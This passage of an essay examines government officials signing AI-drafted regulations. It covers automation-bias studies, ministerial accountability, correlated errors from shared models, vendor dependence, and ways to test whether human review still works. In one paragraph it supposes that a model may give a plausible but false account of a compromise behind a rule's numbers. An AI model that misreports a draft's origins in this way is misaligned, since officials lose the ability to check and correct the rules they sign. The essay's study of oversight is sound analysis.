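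Officials' reliance on algorithms varies more in real offices than in experiments. In 2014, Polish job centres began using a questionnaire and a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, which critics blamed on a lack of time and a fear of annoying supervisors. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, were much more independent. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied a period when a technical fault had given some families the wrong score, and found that screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores.

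The screeners had heard the caller and could read the family's records, so they could judge the case without the score. Officials often lack such independent information when they draft rules. A lawyer who has spent ten years on pipeline safety will notice a strange clause about valves. But Spell's city had never had a data centre, so a council member who read the noise limits had nothing to compare them with.

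The order of work also seems to matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people judge invented criminal defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed people's judgments more when they saw it before forming their own view than when they saw it afterwards. Agencies could easily apply this by requiring officials to write down what they want a rule to do before they ask for a draft, instead of starting by typing keywords into Gemini and reading what comes back.

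Even attentive officials may not improve the result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. The combination also tended to do better when people alone outperformed the AI alone. As AI improves, agencies will therefore find more cases in which an official's corrections make a decision less accurate, which will give them a respectable reason to stop asking for corrections.

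However, officials are supposed to do more than check a draft's accuracy before signing it. Kingsland's ordinance requires data centres to be 500 feet from land zoned for homes, or 300 in some cases. No distance is objectively correct, and residents and developers can reasonably disagree about it. An official who changes 300 to 500 because voters want it has not corrected an error, so experiments that count errors would not measure the part of her job that matters most for democratic control.

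Most of this research also concerns scores and predictions, which are numbers with little argument attached. A language model can generate long arguments for its draft, and the AI systems that beat champion debaters at persuasion would presumably be harder to overrule than a risk score. People may also leave AI-written text unedited, as most HABERMOLT users did with their agents' opinions. Unlike those users, officials have a duty to check the text, but they also have other work waiting.

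### Ministers also sign what they have not written

Ministers in any large country sign rules that civil servants drafted, and often read just a two-page summary before signing. English law accepts this. In 1943 the Carltona food company complained that an official, rather than the minister, had decided to requisition its factory. The Court of Appeal ruled that ministers have too many duties to handle personally, so an official's decision counts as the minister's, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

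Parliaments do not check much either. British ministers make most detailed rules through statutory instruments, which the House of Commons can usually accept or reject but not amend. Between 1979 and 2024, the Commons rejected none of the tens of thousands that governments made. Elected people therefore lost control long before AI, if approving rules without reading them closely counts as losing it.

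In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, a reply to a more hopeful essay by Nick Caputo, the economist Broughel (2026) argues that agencies whose incentives stay the same will use AI to produce better-looking justifications for what they would have done anyway. He calls the result "scrutability theater". The presenter at the Department of Transportation seems to have had a similar view of the department's existing justifications, since an employee recalled him describing most of the introductory text in its rules as "word salad".

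A minister who doubts a rule drafted by an official can call in that official and ask why the distance is 500 feet. The official may say that the industry wanted 200, the fire service wanted 600, and 500 was the compromise. This check is harder with an AI draft, because a model can give an equally plausible account of a compromise that may never have happened. Officials can also object to an order, resign over it or talk to a journalist, as six of them did at the Department of Transportation. But they will know less about what is wrong with the rules if they no longer write them.

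AI drafting also has the advantage of leaving a record. Human drafting leaves few traces, because much of it happens in hallway conversations and phone calls. Spell's chats show which instructions he gave, in order and with dates. If a city kept and published such records, residents could see more of how a rule came about than they can from council minutes.

Speed and volume change the comparison more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency's ten lawyers work a total of 15,000 hours a year and produce 20 rules. Each rule gets 750 hours of human attention. If AI lets them produce 200 rules, each gets 75 hours, though an official would still sign every one. The agency could instead write the same 20 rules and use the saved time to consult people. Zerzan's remark that "we're flooding the zone" suggests that his department preferred more rules, or, given the administration's aims, more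 repeals.

Shared models also make errors less independent. Suppose 50 towns each hire their own lawyer to write a noise rule, and each lawyer has a 4 per cent chance of misreading the state's law. About two towns will get it wrong, and a builder who works in several of them will probably notice the difference. If all 50 ask the same model the same question, there might be a 4 per cent chance that every town gets it wrong. The expected number of bad rules is still two, but when the error happens, no neighbouring town has a correct rule to expose it. Choices that are not errors can spread in the same way. Fifty towns might adopt the distance a model suggests and come to regard it as normal, though no voter had asked for it.

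The opposite is possible if towns use AI to compare rules. Virginia has had the company Vulcan gather its laws, regulations and court decisions into one database. As Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia's AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025) explains, AI agents then work out whether a statute requires each regulation or leaves the matter to the agency. They could find, for example, an agency that charges a $300 fine when the statute allows $200. This returns to the legislature a decision that officials had taken from it. But Vulcan also offers to generate new statutory and regulatory text, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*. A state that used the same product to write and check its rules would want an independent check as well.

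Governments have relied on consultants and software firms for decades, but a firm that supplies the drafting has a different kind of influence. If it updates its model, the same instruction may produce a stricter or more lenient rule, and the ministry might not notice. Pérez reports that Albania built Diella on technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Kingsland's manager used a free account, and OpenAI usually reserves its most advanced models for paying customers, so the company's pricing helped determine the quality of the city's laws. Governments could reduce this dependence by running models on their own computers, or by asking two suppliers for drafts and having officials decide wherever the drafts differ.

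### How to measure whether a signature matters

Counting how often officials amend AI drafts would be misleading on its own. An official who changes nothing may not have read the draft, or she may have given such careful instructions that it needed no changes. Court reversals are also hard to interpret while agencies conceal their use of AI, because people can't challenge what they don't know about. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes concern that AI will make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. If so, we should expect courts to overturn more of them, but only once agencies have to hand over their records.

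An agency could test its officials by planting changes in AI drafts before the officials review them, then removing any they miss before the rule takes effect. Suppose it plants 20 mistakes, such as a reference to a repealed law, and 20 altered choices, such as 300 feet where the minister had asked for 500. If officials find 18 of the mistakes but only 6 of the altered choices, they are proofreading well but no longer making sure that the rule does what the minister wanted. The agency would need to plant the same changes in human drafts for comparison, since busy officials may miss just as many there.

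Researchers could also trace where the choices in a finished rule came from. They would list every number and condition that people might dispute, then use the drafts and chat records to find out whether each came from a law, an official's instruction, a public comment, another town's rule or the model. If the model's share grew from year to year while officials' instructions got shorter, human sign-off would be turning into a formality.

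The best test would come when an election brings in a minister who wants different rules. Researchers could count how many of the changes she promised appear in the rules two years later, comparing offices that draft with AI to offices that do not. The AI offices might do better, since new ministers often fail to change human bureaucracies. If they did worse, researchers could ask whether she had been unable to get the drafts she wanted or had changed her mind after reading the AI's advice. A minister who changed her mind would say that she was still in charge. To check, researchers would have to see whether a different model would have given her the same advice.
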